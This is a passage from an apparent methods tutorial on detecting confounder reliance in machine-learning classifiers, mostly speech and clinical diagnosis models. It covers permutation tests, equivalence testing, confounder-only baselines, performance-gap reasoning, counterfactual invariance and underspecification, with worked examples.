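Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across strata, which the researcher estimates from the data. Suppose overall accuracy is 80% and τ is 5 points. If a stratum of 25 people has an observed accuracy of 60%, its standard error is 9.8 points, so w = 25/(25 + 96) = 0.21 and its adjusted accuracy is 76%. With 400 people, the standard error would be about 2.4 points and the adjusted accuracy 64%. A mixed-effects model makes a similar adjustment if the strata enter it as random effects. Shrinkage can conceal a small stratum in which the classifier really fails, so the unadjusted accuracy and the number of people should appear beside the adjusted accuracy.

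### Searching for strata with SHIFT

A classifier may also fail in a stratum that nobody thought to define, such as older patients with many hospital visits. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a procedure that searches for groups in which a classifier's performance falls sharply between two settings.

Before running SHIFT's two stages, the researcher chooses the smallest group to consider, for example 5% of the population, and the largest tolerable drop in performance.

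1. The first stage tests whether any group of at least that size suffers a fall larger than the tolerance. It tests separately for falls due to a change in the inputs, P(X), and falls due to a change in the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X).
2. If it finds such a group, the second stage tests whether a change in only a few variables is enough to explain the falls in performance.

Both stages split the data in two. A machine-learning model identifies a candidate group in one part, and the test uses only the other part, so the search does not bias the result. For recordings, the researcher should split the data by speaker.

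Singh and colleagues applied an academic hospital's model for predicting readmissions to a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The second stage identified the number of emergency department visits as a likely cause, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this variable differently. After they corrected it, the test for changes in the inputs was no longer significant. The loss of significance alone would not show that the fall had shrunk, for the reason given above, but finding an actual data error makes the explanation convincing.

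In a second example, a model trained to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska lost 13.7% of accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4% in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana data. Retraining only for the affected group, using only the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 when retraining for everyone on all variables. The intervals overlap considerably, and Singh and colleagues report no paired test.

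A negative result from SHIFT is weak evidence that there is no difference. In simulations with 8,000 cases per setting, the first stage detected a real change in outcomes 56% of the time, though this was far better than the two alternatives tested. The second stage flags a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject it, so in a small data set it may flag almost every variable.

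### Power and claims of no gap

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. In the microphone example, the test has about a 24% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points, so a non-significant result was likely from the start. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of speakers per microphone should be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) × (6.8 / 30) / 0.08² ≈ 100

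With 300 recordings per speaker instead of 30, the number would fall only to about 90.

The variance in such a calculation usually comes from a pilot study, which can mislead if it is small. Hong and colleagues used a pilot test on three people to plan a comparison between a random forest of 10 decision trees and one of 100. The smaller forest scored 0.015 lower in the pilot and 0.072 lower in the full test on 25 people.

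A non-significant difference does not show that a classifier performs equally well in two conditions. In *Text Scores Do Not Establish Performance on Lexically Non-Diagnostic Speech Tasks* (2026), which compares versions of a speech model on recordings from 16 speakers, the stated rule is that an interval including zero leaves the comparison unresolved. To claim that there is no meaningful gap, the researcher needs an equivalence test:

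1. Before looking at the results, choose a margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter in practice.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the gap, resampling or clustering by speaker.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. In the microphone example, the interval runs from −2.5 to 18.5 points. It includes zero and extends beyond the 5-point margin, so the data don't establish either that there is a gap or that any gap is within the margin.

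A noninferiority test is one-sided and aims to establish only that a candidate is not worse than a reference by more than the margin. Hong and colleagues set a margin of 0.036 for the smaller forest. The 95% interval for its difference from the larger one was −0.097 to −0.047, entirely below −0.036, so the smaller forest was worse by more than the margin allowed.

Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes more data than most speech collections contain. If the detector's true accuracy were 80% on both microphones, a researcher would need about 250 speakers per microphone to have an 80% chance of showing that the two accuracies are within 5 points of each other.

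### What a results table should contain

Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions, the standard error beside each score, and a separate row for each paired difference with its interval. The same layout works for the microphone example:

| Condition | Speakers | Recordings | Accuracy | Clustered standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone A | 20 | 600 | 0.80 | 0.043 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
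| Microphone B | 20 | 600 | 0.72 | 0.048 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| A minus B | 40 | 1,200 | 0.08 | 0.064 | −0.05 to 0.21 |

A complete table would also have a row for each of the four combinations of microphone and label, with its number of speakers, because a classifier can be equally accurate on both microphones while over-predicting one label on the first and the other label on the second. With fewer than about ten speakers, the table can also list every speaker's score, or at least the range of the difference between microphones when each speaker in turn is left out.

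The caption should state:

- what "±" or the interval measures, and whether the researcher resampled recordings, speakers, folds or seeds
- whether each speaker or each recording has equal weight
- how many training runs lie behind each score
- how many comparisons the researcher made, including unreported ones, and how the p-values allow for them
- which strata, primary comparison and equivalence margin the researcher fixed before seeing the test results

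## Permutation tests and confounder-only baselines

A researcher with a single score may want to know how much of it the confounder could have produced alone. One approach is to scramble the labels so that only the confounder can still predict them, then retrain the classifier. Another is to train a second classifier on only the confounder.

### Shuffling labels by speaker

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test for nested data:

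1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
2. Keep the speaker-overlapping split, with some of each person's records in the training data and the rest in the test data.
3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels of the test records.
4. Repeat the shuffling, training and scoring many times. The resulting scores form the null distribution.

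Their toy case has eight subjects with two records each, one for training and one for testing. In one of the shuffles, subjects 2 and 3 become controls, and subjects 5 and 8 become cases:

| Subject | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | case | case | case | case | control | control | control | control |
| Shuffled label, both records | case | control | control | case | case | control | control | case |

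The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the disease, but each subject's label is the same in training and test. A classifier that recognises all eight subjects therefore gets an AUC of 1 in every shuffle. If the null distribution lies above 0.5, its location measures how well the classifier can score from identity alone.

In very small collections, a null slightly above 0.5 should be interpreted carefully, because some shuffles resemble the true labelling or its reverse. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight subjects as cases. A classifier that detects the disease perfectly but cannot otherwise tell people apart would get an AUC of 1 for the true labelling and its reverse, 0.75 for the 32 labellings that keep or change three quarters of the labels, and 0.5 for the other 36. The average is 0.63. It would be 0.59 with 11 people in each group and about 0.53 with 120.

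Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to smartphone data from age-matched men with and without Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 men, the null distribution was centred at an AUC of 0.95, much higher than the small sample could explain, and the score with the true labels fell in the middle of it. For a finger-tapping task, also with 22 men, the null distribution again lay above 0.5, but the score with the true labels was in its upper tail.

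In both tasks the null was centred above 0.5, which shows that the classifier could learn to recognise people. Comparing the true score with the null shows whether it also learned something about the disease. The tapping classifier did, but the voice classifier gave no sign of it. The voice result is weak evidence, however, because its null was centred at 0.95, which left little room for a disease signal to raise the score.

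The null moved closer to 0.5 in larger groups, of up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say this is because more people are harder to tell apart. But the smallest groups included only people with at least 100 recordings, while the largest included anyone with at least ten, so in larger groups the classifiers probably also had fewer recordings of each voice to learn from.

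The test is relevant to Saeb and colleagues' dispute with Little about held-out subjects. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting when they tested on new people, as Little had warned. But the classifiers also scored well on shuffled labels, which contained no disease pattern to underfit, so underfitting alone cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of split.

The p-value for the second question is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels. That share needs a small correction, which *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) takes from earlier statistical work:

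p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/1,001. The same paper recommends shuffling for speaker-independent tests too, and repeating the whole analysis for each shuffle, including building the folds and choosing the settings. Otherwise the null distribution doesn't account for any gains from tuning.

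*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) applied the subject-wise test to 1,600 movements in which 40 children, half of them autistic, reached for a bottle. With a speaker-overlapping split, the classifier was right about every movement, even when the training set included only four children. A classifier trained to identify the child was also perfect. The true score did not differ significantly from the null (p = 0.170). Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, this p-value means that about 17% of the shuffles also reached 100%. Accuracy on this split therefore could not show whether the classifier had learned anything about autism.

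Cavallo and colleagues' classifier was 75% accurate on children who were not in the training data, significantly above a null distribution centred near 50% (p = 0.010). When they instead chose the settings using a split that put movements from the same child in both the training and validation sets, accuracy on new children fell to 58%, which was not significantly above chance. Letting people overlap in validation can therefore make a classifier less accurate on new people, even when the final test is sound.

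The subject-wise shuffle does not work for crossed data, because a person with several labels has no single label to exchange. *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (2024) instead shuffled the labels of individual samples in its crossed tasks. Scores fell to chance, as they should if identity does not predict the label.

### Shuffling labels within strata

When a confounder such as age band or microphone has people with and without the disease in each stratum, a researcher can shuffle the labels within each stratum. Statisticians call this restricted permutation. In the microphone example, the researcher would shuffle the 450 "depressed" and 50 "not depressed" labels among the training recordings from microphone A, do the same for B, and also shuffle within each microphone in the test data. Afterwards 90% of the recordings from A are still labelled "depressed",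 so the microphone predicts the label as well as before, but among recordings from the same microphone the voice no longer has any connection with the label.

The null hypothesis is that the input carries no information about the label beyond what the confounder gives. A true score above nearly all the shuffled ones is therefore evidence of a further signal. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the test is valid for any choice of score, but some choices are much better than others. In the example, if the classifier can detect the microphone, pooled accuracy has a null distribution centred at 90%, the same accuracy a voice-only detector gets. The average AUC within strata has a null distribution centred at 0.5, so it would readily distinguish the voice-only detector from the null.

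Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, applied restricted permutation to Parkinson's detection from walking, with six strata defined by gender and age. The null was centred near an AUC of 0.7, and the true scores were above 0.81. After they matched patients and controls, the null moved to 0.5. Weighting the cases instead moved it only part of the way. The null was also much lower with two age bands than with four, because patients were still older than controls within each of the two wider bands.

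They also used the location of the null distribution to measure how much the classifier had learned from the confounder. A year later, *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) showed that this measure is biased whenever the disease affects the features.

In the microphone example, suppose the microphones leave no trace in the sound and quiet speech matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. Because 90% of the people on A are depressed, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the recordings from A are quiet. After the shuffle, a detector that equates quiet speech with depression is still right on 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 76% of them, and the same holds for B. The null is therefore centred at 76% even though the detector cannot use the microphone, so the 76% is not a measure of confounding. Comparing the detector's 90% accuracy on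 the true labels with this null is still a fair test for signal beyond the confounder.

Restricted permutation also needs strata that contain both labels. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) pooled walking data on 133 people from three sites, one with only Parkinson's patients and one with only controls. Shuffling within sites could change only the 35 labels from the third site. It gave a null with an average AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.498 for unrestricted shuffling, and the paper treats the within-site null as purely descriptive. Because the other 98 people kept their true diagnoses, the 0.867 may reflect real signs of Parkinson's disease as well as differences between sites.

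### Testing for dependence among cases with the same label

A test of reliance makes the opposite comparison. It holds the label fixed and checks whether the classifier's output varies with the confounder. If the label weren't fixed, even a voice-only detector would seem to rely on the microphone, because it gives higher scores overall on microphone A, where more of the people recorded are depressed.

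In place of restricted permutation, Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed drawing a causal diagram and checking whether the data show the pattern of dependence it implies. In their diagram, age and Parkinson's disease both affect how people walk, and the walking data determine the classifier's score. The diagram implies that:

- if age confounds the classifier, the score depends on age among people with the same diagnosis, and age is associated with diagnosis
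- if matching has worked, age and diagnosis are independent in the matched data
- if the researcher has successfully removed age from the features, the score is independent of age given the diagnosis
- if the score reflects age alone, it is independent of diagnosis given age.

The method assumes that the diagram is correct. It also assumes "faithfulness", meaning that no two effects cancel exactly and hide a real dependence.

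On data from 3,944 people, matching passed the check. Weighting passed with rank correlations but failed with a test that can also detect curved relationships. Residualisation, which subtracts from each feature the value that a regression on age predicts, failed even though the AUC was higher than with no adjustment. Subtracting a different amount at each age had turned a yes-or-no feature into one that revealed people's ages, and the random forest used that information.

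Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed two tests that need only the labels, the confounder values and the predictions of a finished model:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a small p-value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | Given the label, the predictions are independent of the confounder | The predictions vary with the confounder in a way the label does not explain |
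| Full confounder test | Given the confounder, the predictions are independent of the label | The confounder does not account for everything the model predicts |

A developer therefore hopes for a large p-value in the partial test and a small one in the full test. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used both tests to check whether demographic variables explained its predictions.

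In the simple case of two labels and two microphones, the researcher runs the partial test by shuffling the microphones among the depressed people and, separately, among the healthy people, recalculating the association between microphone and prediction each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the association is at least as strong as in the real data. The researcher does not have to retrain the classifier. If each speaker made several recordings, the researcher should shuffle speakers rather than individual recordings.

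With a continuous label, such as a severity score, there may be no two people with the same value to exchange. Spisak then estimates how the confounder is distributed at each value of the label and favours shuffles that fit this estimate. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this technique and proves that the error in the estimate puts an upper limit on the excess of false alarms. The test therefore relies on the estimate being accurate. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no such test for continuous data can control false alarms under every distribution and still have useful power. Spisak's simulations also show that partial rank correlation, a common shortcut, gives too many false alarms when the data are even slightly non-normal or nonlinear.

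In those simulations, with 1,000 cases, the test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when it explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 cases, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. A large p-value from a small speech collection is therefore only weak evidence that the predictions are free of confounding.

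Spisak tested a classifier that used brain scans to distinguish 402 autistic people from 464 others, with an AUC of 0.71. After controlling for diagnosis, its predictions still depended on both the imaging centre and head motion (p < 0.0001 for each). COMBAT, a widely used method for harmonising scans from different centres, raised the AUC to 0.75 but left a detectable dependence on the centre (p = 0.009). Regressing the centre out of the features gave the same AUC with no detectable dependence on the centre.

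### Baselines that see only the confounder

A confounder-only baseline uses the same training and test cases as the main classifier, but its only input is the confounder. The main classifier's score is then compared with the baseline's score instead of with chance. In the COVID-19 study, the baseline's input was the answer to the question about symptoms.

For speaker identity, the researcher can train a classifier to recognise people and then look up the diagnosis of the person it names. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* did this with a depression data set. The baseline never saw a diagnosis in training, but its per-person AUC was 1.000, the same as that of an ordinary depression classifier tested on people who were also in its training data. Identity was enough to explain the perfect score, but the depression classifier still scored 0.959 on new people, so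 the tie did not mean that the recordings lacked other information about depression.

Often nobody recorded the confounder, so the researcher has to build the baseline from a part of the input that should be irrelevant. In a widely used collection of real and synthetic speech, the real recordings have longer silences at the start and end. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) cites work in which a model that used only the length of the opening silence detected synthetic speech well above chance.

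In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on only the silent parts of the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recorded picture descriptions. It identified Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for full recordings. They included one recording per person, so the classifier could not rely on recognising speakers. After they removed steady background noise and equalised the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence but only to 82% on full recordings. The 63.1% may be no better than always predicting the disease, which 168 of the 267 participants (63%) had.

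However, silence can also carry information about disease. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) found that including silence raised the AUC for separating dementia from normal cognition by 10–15%, probably because people with dementia hesitate and search for words. Liu and colleagues joined the silences together, which hides the length of individual pauses, and the effect of noise removal suggests that recording conditions explain their result. With the pauses left in place, it would be harder to tell whether hesitation or recording conditions explained a result.

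Altering the background of recordings can help identify the cue a classifier uses. In the dysarthria collection that Jouaiti and Ma studied, equalising the volume left the score on silence at 0.92. Removing noise lowered the score on silence from 0.90 to 0.74 with the same features, and slightly raised the score on full recordings. The cue in the silence therefore seems to be the character of the noise more than its level, but this is tentative because there were about three test speakers.

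### A tie between source and image

*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) examined scans of mouse skulls pooled from 23 laboratory studies. One neural network distinguished mutant mice from controls with an accuracy of 0.872, while a baseline given only the study each skull came from scored 0.874. A second network identified which of 16 genes was affected with an accuracy of 0.848, compared with 0.720 for a baseline given the study, strain, sex and three other recorded variables.

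They recommend six diagnostics:

1. Tabulate the labels against the sources. Every gene label came from a single study, and knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the gene. The table shows that a shortcut exists but not that the model takes it.
2. Score a baseline that has only the recorded source and background. This gave the 0.874 and 0.720.
3. Score the model within each source. In studies that contributed both mutants and controls, the network recognised only 17 of 53 controls (32%), compared with 96% of the controls from studies without mutants.
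4. Check whether mistakes stay within the source. Only 2 of the gene network's 20 errors named a gene from another study. A network that truly recognised mutations would also stay within the right study, so this check cannot prove that the model uses the source.
5. Compare the errors with the labels available in each source. Eighteen errors confused genes from the same study and mouse strain, against 2.2 expected by chance. Many of these genes are biologically related, which makes the errors look insightful, but laboratories tend to study related genes together.
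6. Check whether error patterns recur in other data. The network tended to miss the gene *Spry4* in the test set and *Spry2* in the validation set, so neither pattern deserves a biological explanation.

A rule that labels every skull from a control-only study a control, and every other skull a mutant, correctly classifies 158 of the 211 test controls and all 211 mutants. Its balanced accuracy is 0.874, the same as the baseline's. The network correctly classified 168 controls and 200 mutants, a total of 368 skulls against the rule's 369. But it correctly classified 17 controls that the rule misses, and misclassified 18 skulls that the rule gets right.

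A tie thus means that the overall score is no evidence of learning beyond the source, but the model may not be using the source. In the microphone example, the voice-only detector ties with the microphone-only baseline at 90% without using the microphone. The third diagnostic distinguishes models that use the source from those that don't, because the voice-only detector is equally accurate in every cell, whereas the skull network fails on most controls from studies that also supplied mutants.

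A classifier that beats the confounder-only baseline may still be relying on a confounder. The gene network's 13-point lead could come from skull shape or from something nobody recorded. The laboratory used three scanners, for example, and the data do not include which one scanned each skull. Researchers cannot settle the question by shuffling genes across studies or holding out a study, because each gene occurs in only one study.

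More could be tested for mutants and controls, because some studies included both. Schuler and Schuler selected 924 skulls so that study, strain, age group and sex could not predict the label, and retrained the network on them. The network's average AUC within strata was 0.77 to 0.79, so a signal remained after matching. The AUC was only 0.63 to 0.65 on studies left out of training. Differences in how mutations change the skull could explain the drop, but so could differences in scanning between studies.

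## What a performance gap shows about reliance on the confounder

A classifier that scores worse in one part of the data than in another does not necessarily rely on the confounder, though researchers often conclude that it does. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which parts they compared. A classifier can have a gap between strata, such as men and women or microphone A and microphone B, without a gap between aligned and conflicting cases, and vice versa.

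### Two kinds of gap

Suppose microphone B is noisier than microphone A, and a detector that uses only the voice correctly classifies 90% of the people recorded on A and 80% of those recorded on B, regardless of label. Its accuracy differs by ten points between the strata, even though it never uses the microphone as a clue to the diagnosis.

The microphone-only detector has no gap between strata, even though it uses nothing except the microphone. It always outputs "depressed" for people recorded on microphone A and "not depressed" for people recorded on microphone B, so with b = 0.9 it classifies about 90% of each group correctly.

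| Accuracy (%) | Depressed, A | Healthy, A | Depressed, B | Healthy, B | Gap between strata | Gap between aligned and conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice detector, noisy B | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Microphone-only detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A little algebra explains the pattern. Let p(y, z) be the share of people in a cell for whom the detector outputs "depressed". Accuracy is p for a depressed person and 1 − p for a healthy one. If all four cells have equal weight, then

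aligned − conflicting = ½ × {[p(dep, A) − p(dep, B)] + [p(healthy, A) − p(healthy, B)]}

stratum A − stratum B = ½ × {[p(dep, A) − p(dep, B)] − [p(healthy, A) − p(healthy, B)]}

Each square bracket compares people with the same label but different microphones. The aligned-conflicting gap is therefore the average amount by which microphone A raises the rate of "depressed" outputs when the label stays fixed, which is close to the definition of reliance. The gap between strata subtracts one bracket from the other, so if a microphone raises that rate equally for both labels, the effect cancels out.

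For the voice detector, the brackets are +0.1 and −0.1. A test of dependence that used only depressed people would flag this detector too, even though the noise only makes its answers worse, without favouring either label.

### The argument from a gap to reliance

Written out in full, the usual argument runs:

1. The classifier scores higher on aligned cases than on conflicting ones.
2. The two sets of cases differ only in how the label and the confounder are paired.
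3. The difference is too large to be chance.
4. Therefore the classifier's output depends on features that carry the confounder.

Premise 3 is a matter for the significance tests described earlier, with speakers as the unit. Premise 2 is where the argument usually breaks.

A difference in the mix of labels can produce a gap between aligned and conflicting cases even when the detector ignores the microphone. Suppose a test set has 450 depressed and 50 healthy people on microphone A, and 20 depressed and 480 healthy people on microphone B. On either microphone, the detector correctly classifies 95% of depressed people and 75% of healthy ones. Depressed people make up 48% of the aligned cases (depressed on A, healthy on B) and 29% of the conflicting ones, so accuracy is 84.7% on the aligned cases and 80.7% on the conflicting ones. Giving the four combinations of label and microphone equal weight,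 as in the formula above, removes this gap.

Wrong labels do more damage. Take 1,000 people in the proportions of the original microphone table, and suppose that 5% of the diagnoses are wrong at random. Of the 450 people on A who are depressed, about 22 are labelled "not depressed". Only 47 or 48 healthy people on A share that label, so nearly a third of the cell consists of labelling errors, compared with less than 1% of the cell for people on A labelled "depressed". A voice-only detector that correctly identifies the true condition of 90% of people scores 89.5% on the aligned cases and 64.3% on the conflicting ones, a gap of 25 points even though it does not rely on the microphone at all. The stronger the association in the data, the larger the share of apparent conflicting cases that are labelling errors. There are few apparent conflicting cases, so a clinician who does not know which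 microphone was used can re-examine them all, together with a sample of the aligned cases.

Conflicting cases may also be harder to classify. The depressed people on microphone A are hospital patients and may be severely ill, while those on B are volunteers with milder symptoms. Suppose a detector that responds only to the voice correctly classifies 95% of severe cases, 70% of mild ones and 90% of healthy people. It scores 92.5% on the aligned cells and 80% on the conflicting cells. The argument's conclusion still strictly holds, because the output depends on severity, and severity carries information about the microphone in these data. But the gap is no evidence that the detector responds to the sound of the microphone, which is what the researcher wanted to know. Comparing people with similar questionnaire scores would help answer that question, and recording the same speech on both microphones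 at once would settle it.

Selection causes similar problems. A healthy control recorded at a hospital may have been there for another illness, and may sound tired or slow because of it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues describe selection in smartphone studies of Parkinson's disease. Younger people are more at ease with the technology and more likely to enrol, and patients are more motivated to enrol than healthy people. The older healthy people who do enrol are the conflicting cases, and they may be fitter or more skilled with a phone than most people their age.

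Nested data contain no conflicting cases, so a researcher who holds out speakers compares known speakers with new ones. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that the two conditions differ only in whether the classifier could recognise the speaker. But they also differ in coverage, which Little and colleagues discuss as a rival explanation for the performance gap. If an unusual speaker is held out, the training data may contain no similar voice, so the classifier underfits.

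Poor coverage and reliance on speaker identity can affect the same classifier, but they should produce partly different results. If coverage is the problem, the errors should fall mainly on speakers who resemble nobody in the training data, and adding other people to that data should reduce them. If identity is the problem, the classifier should also score well on known speakers when the researcher retrains it with labels shuffled by speaker.

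### Gaps that the best possible classifier would have

Unequal difficulty is the normal state of affairs, and as Pfohl and colleagues show, even the best possible classifier generally has gaps between subgroups.

For example, suppose the best possible classifier correctly classifies 95% of clear recordings and 60% of ambiguous ones, and the relation between sound and diagnosis is the same at every age. If 80% of young people's recordings are clear, compared with 40% of old people's, the classifier's accuracy is 88% for the young and 74% for the old, even though it receives no information about age and could not do better for anyone.

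Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to sort such cases by what differs between the subgroups. For the best classifier that is not told the subgroup, four simple structures give these results:

| Structure | What differs between subgroups | What stays the same | Variable that accounts for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of inputs, P(X) | P(Y given X) | The inputs |
| Label shift | How common the label is, P(Y) | P(X given Y) | The label |
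| Outcome shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | Neither |
| Presentation shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | Neither |

The example with clear and ambiguous recordings is a covariate shift, and the noisy microphone is a presentation shift. Among people with the same label, the best classifier's output is guaranteed to be independent of the subgroup only under label shift. In the other three structures, a classifier can fail a test for that independence even when nothing is wrong with it.

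Their weighted evaluation asks whether a chosen variable V accounts for a gap. The researcher weights every person in the whole population by the probability that somebody with that value of V belongs to the subgroup, and computes

T = performance in the subgroup − weighted performance in the whole population

If young and old people are equally common in the example, accuracy is 81% overall and 74% for the old, a difference of −7 points. An ambiguous recording has a 75% chance of coming from an old person, and a clear one has a 33% chance. When we weight each recording by this chance, accuracy for the whole population is also 74%, so T is zero and the mix of recordings explains the gap.

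Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The inputs explained more of the differences between groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. For insurance, adding a person's group to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, so the relationship between the other inputs and insurance coverage probably varied by group.

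They point out that under covariate shift, any classifier that is not told the subgroup gets T = 0 after weighting on the inputs, even a very bad one. T = 0 therefore doesn't show whether the gap was impossible to close or arose because the training data contained too few old people.

Weighting is also a problem when the subgroup can be identified from the input, as a microphone often can from a recording. The weights are then close to 1 for members of the subgroup and close to 0 for everybody else, so the weighted population is almost the same as the subgroup, and T is close to zero whatever the classifier does. For such recordings, the researcher should weight on a few measured variables, such as age and severity, instead of the recording itself.

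### Counterfactual invariance

A more exact way to say that a classifier ignores the microphone is that its output would have been the same if the person had used the other one. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this counterfactual invariance. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the confounder had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

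f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this equation directly. But it has consequences that a researcher can check, and they depend on how the data came about:

- If the label affects the input, as depression affects the voice, the output of an invariant classifier is independent of Z among cases with the same label.
- If the input affects the label, as the text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful, and a common cause links label and confounder, the output is independent of Z overall.
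- If the input affects the label and the link comes from how cases entered the data, the output is again independent of Z given the label, provided the association is purely spurious.

Choosing the wrong test can lead evaluators to reject a good classifier. For example, the voice-only detector passes the test of independence within each label but fails the test of overall independence.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of clothing. They planted a confounder by altering the words "the" and "a", for example turning "the" into "thexxxxx", and trained a language model to predict the review's score. During training, they penalised differences in the distribution of outputs between the two values of the confounder, using one of two penalties. Then they switched the planted marks in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed. The penalty that compared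 reviews with the same label, which suits these data, reduced the share of changed labels to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best. In an experiment with natural text, where they swapped positive and negative adjectives, the model was more sensitive to the swap when trained with the unsuitable penalty than when trained with none.

Invariance also helps under confounding shift. Models trained without a penalty at b = 0.3 to predict helpfulness scored below chance on test data with b = 0.8. Models trained with the suitable penalty lost much less accuracy under this shift, but were somewhat less accurate than the unpenalized models on data like the training data.

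### Why the absence of a gap proves little

Passing an independence test does not establish invariance, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how much the two can differ, using an example with only two binary variables. The example also applies to the microphones.

For any depressed person, the detector would output "depressed" on both microphones, on neither, only on A, or only on B. Suppose it outputs "depressed" for half of the depressed people on each microphone. Different mixes of these four patterns would produce the same data. Perhaps half the people would get that output on both microphones and half on neither, in which case the microphone makes no difference to anyone. Or perhaps half would get it only on A and half only on B, in which case changing the microphone would change the output for everyone.

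Such cancellation is plausible. A microphone that boosts low frequencies might raise scores for people with deep voices and lower them for people with high voices. Splitting the data by sex would then reveal two opposite effects that the average had hidden.

By Fawkes and Evans's formula, if the rate of "depressed" outputs is p on both microphones, the share of people whose output would change with the microphone can be anywhere from 0 to 2 × min(p, 1 − p). They conclude that no set of independence conditions limits the degree of invariance. High accuracy does limit how many outputs can change. If a detector is right about 90% of depressed people on each microphone, and the people on the two microphones are comparable, at most 20% of depressed people would get a different output on the other microphone. High accuracy in all four cells is therefore better evidence than the absence of a gap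 that few outputs depend on the microphone.

They also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so, roughly, a randomly chosen model would almost never be invariant. The proof concerns exact invariance, which a detector fails even if its output would change for only one person in a thousand, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

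Accuracy can hide reliance on the confounder in other ways. Suppose microphone A adds 0.1 to every score, moving depressed people from 0.75 to 0.85 and healthy people from 0.15 to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, no answer changes and every gap is zero. But a clinic that lowers the threshold to 0.2 to catch more cases will flag every healthy person recorded on A. Comparing scores between microphones among people with the same label would have revealed the problem. The gap can also be zero if the conflicting cases happen to be easier, because this can offset the errors that reliance causes.

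### Equal scores and different reliance

The voice-only and microphone-only detectors are both 90% accurate on data with the original proportions. If voice and microphone are independent given the label, even a detector that combines them ideally is only 90% accurate, because the two cues are equally strong and it has to guess whenever they disagree. Accuracy on such data therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three detectors.

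D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on ordinary test data. They look for differences between such classifiers with three kinds of stress test:

- Stratified tests compare scores across strata.
- Shifted tests use data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images from a new camera.
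- Contrastive tests alter one aspect of an input and check whether the output changes.

A contrastive test is the most direct check for reliance, since each input serves as its own control. But the test is less reliable if the alteration changes anything besides the confounder, and a crude imitation of microphone A may also change the voice.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. On a task that required working out which person a pronoun refers to, the models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each model's treatment of male and female pronouns followed the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. On a sentence similarity task, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

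They found the same kind of variation in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that are not needed for the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in models that had performed almost equally before. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions for largely different patients and times. A model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data, so relying on it had not improved performance there.

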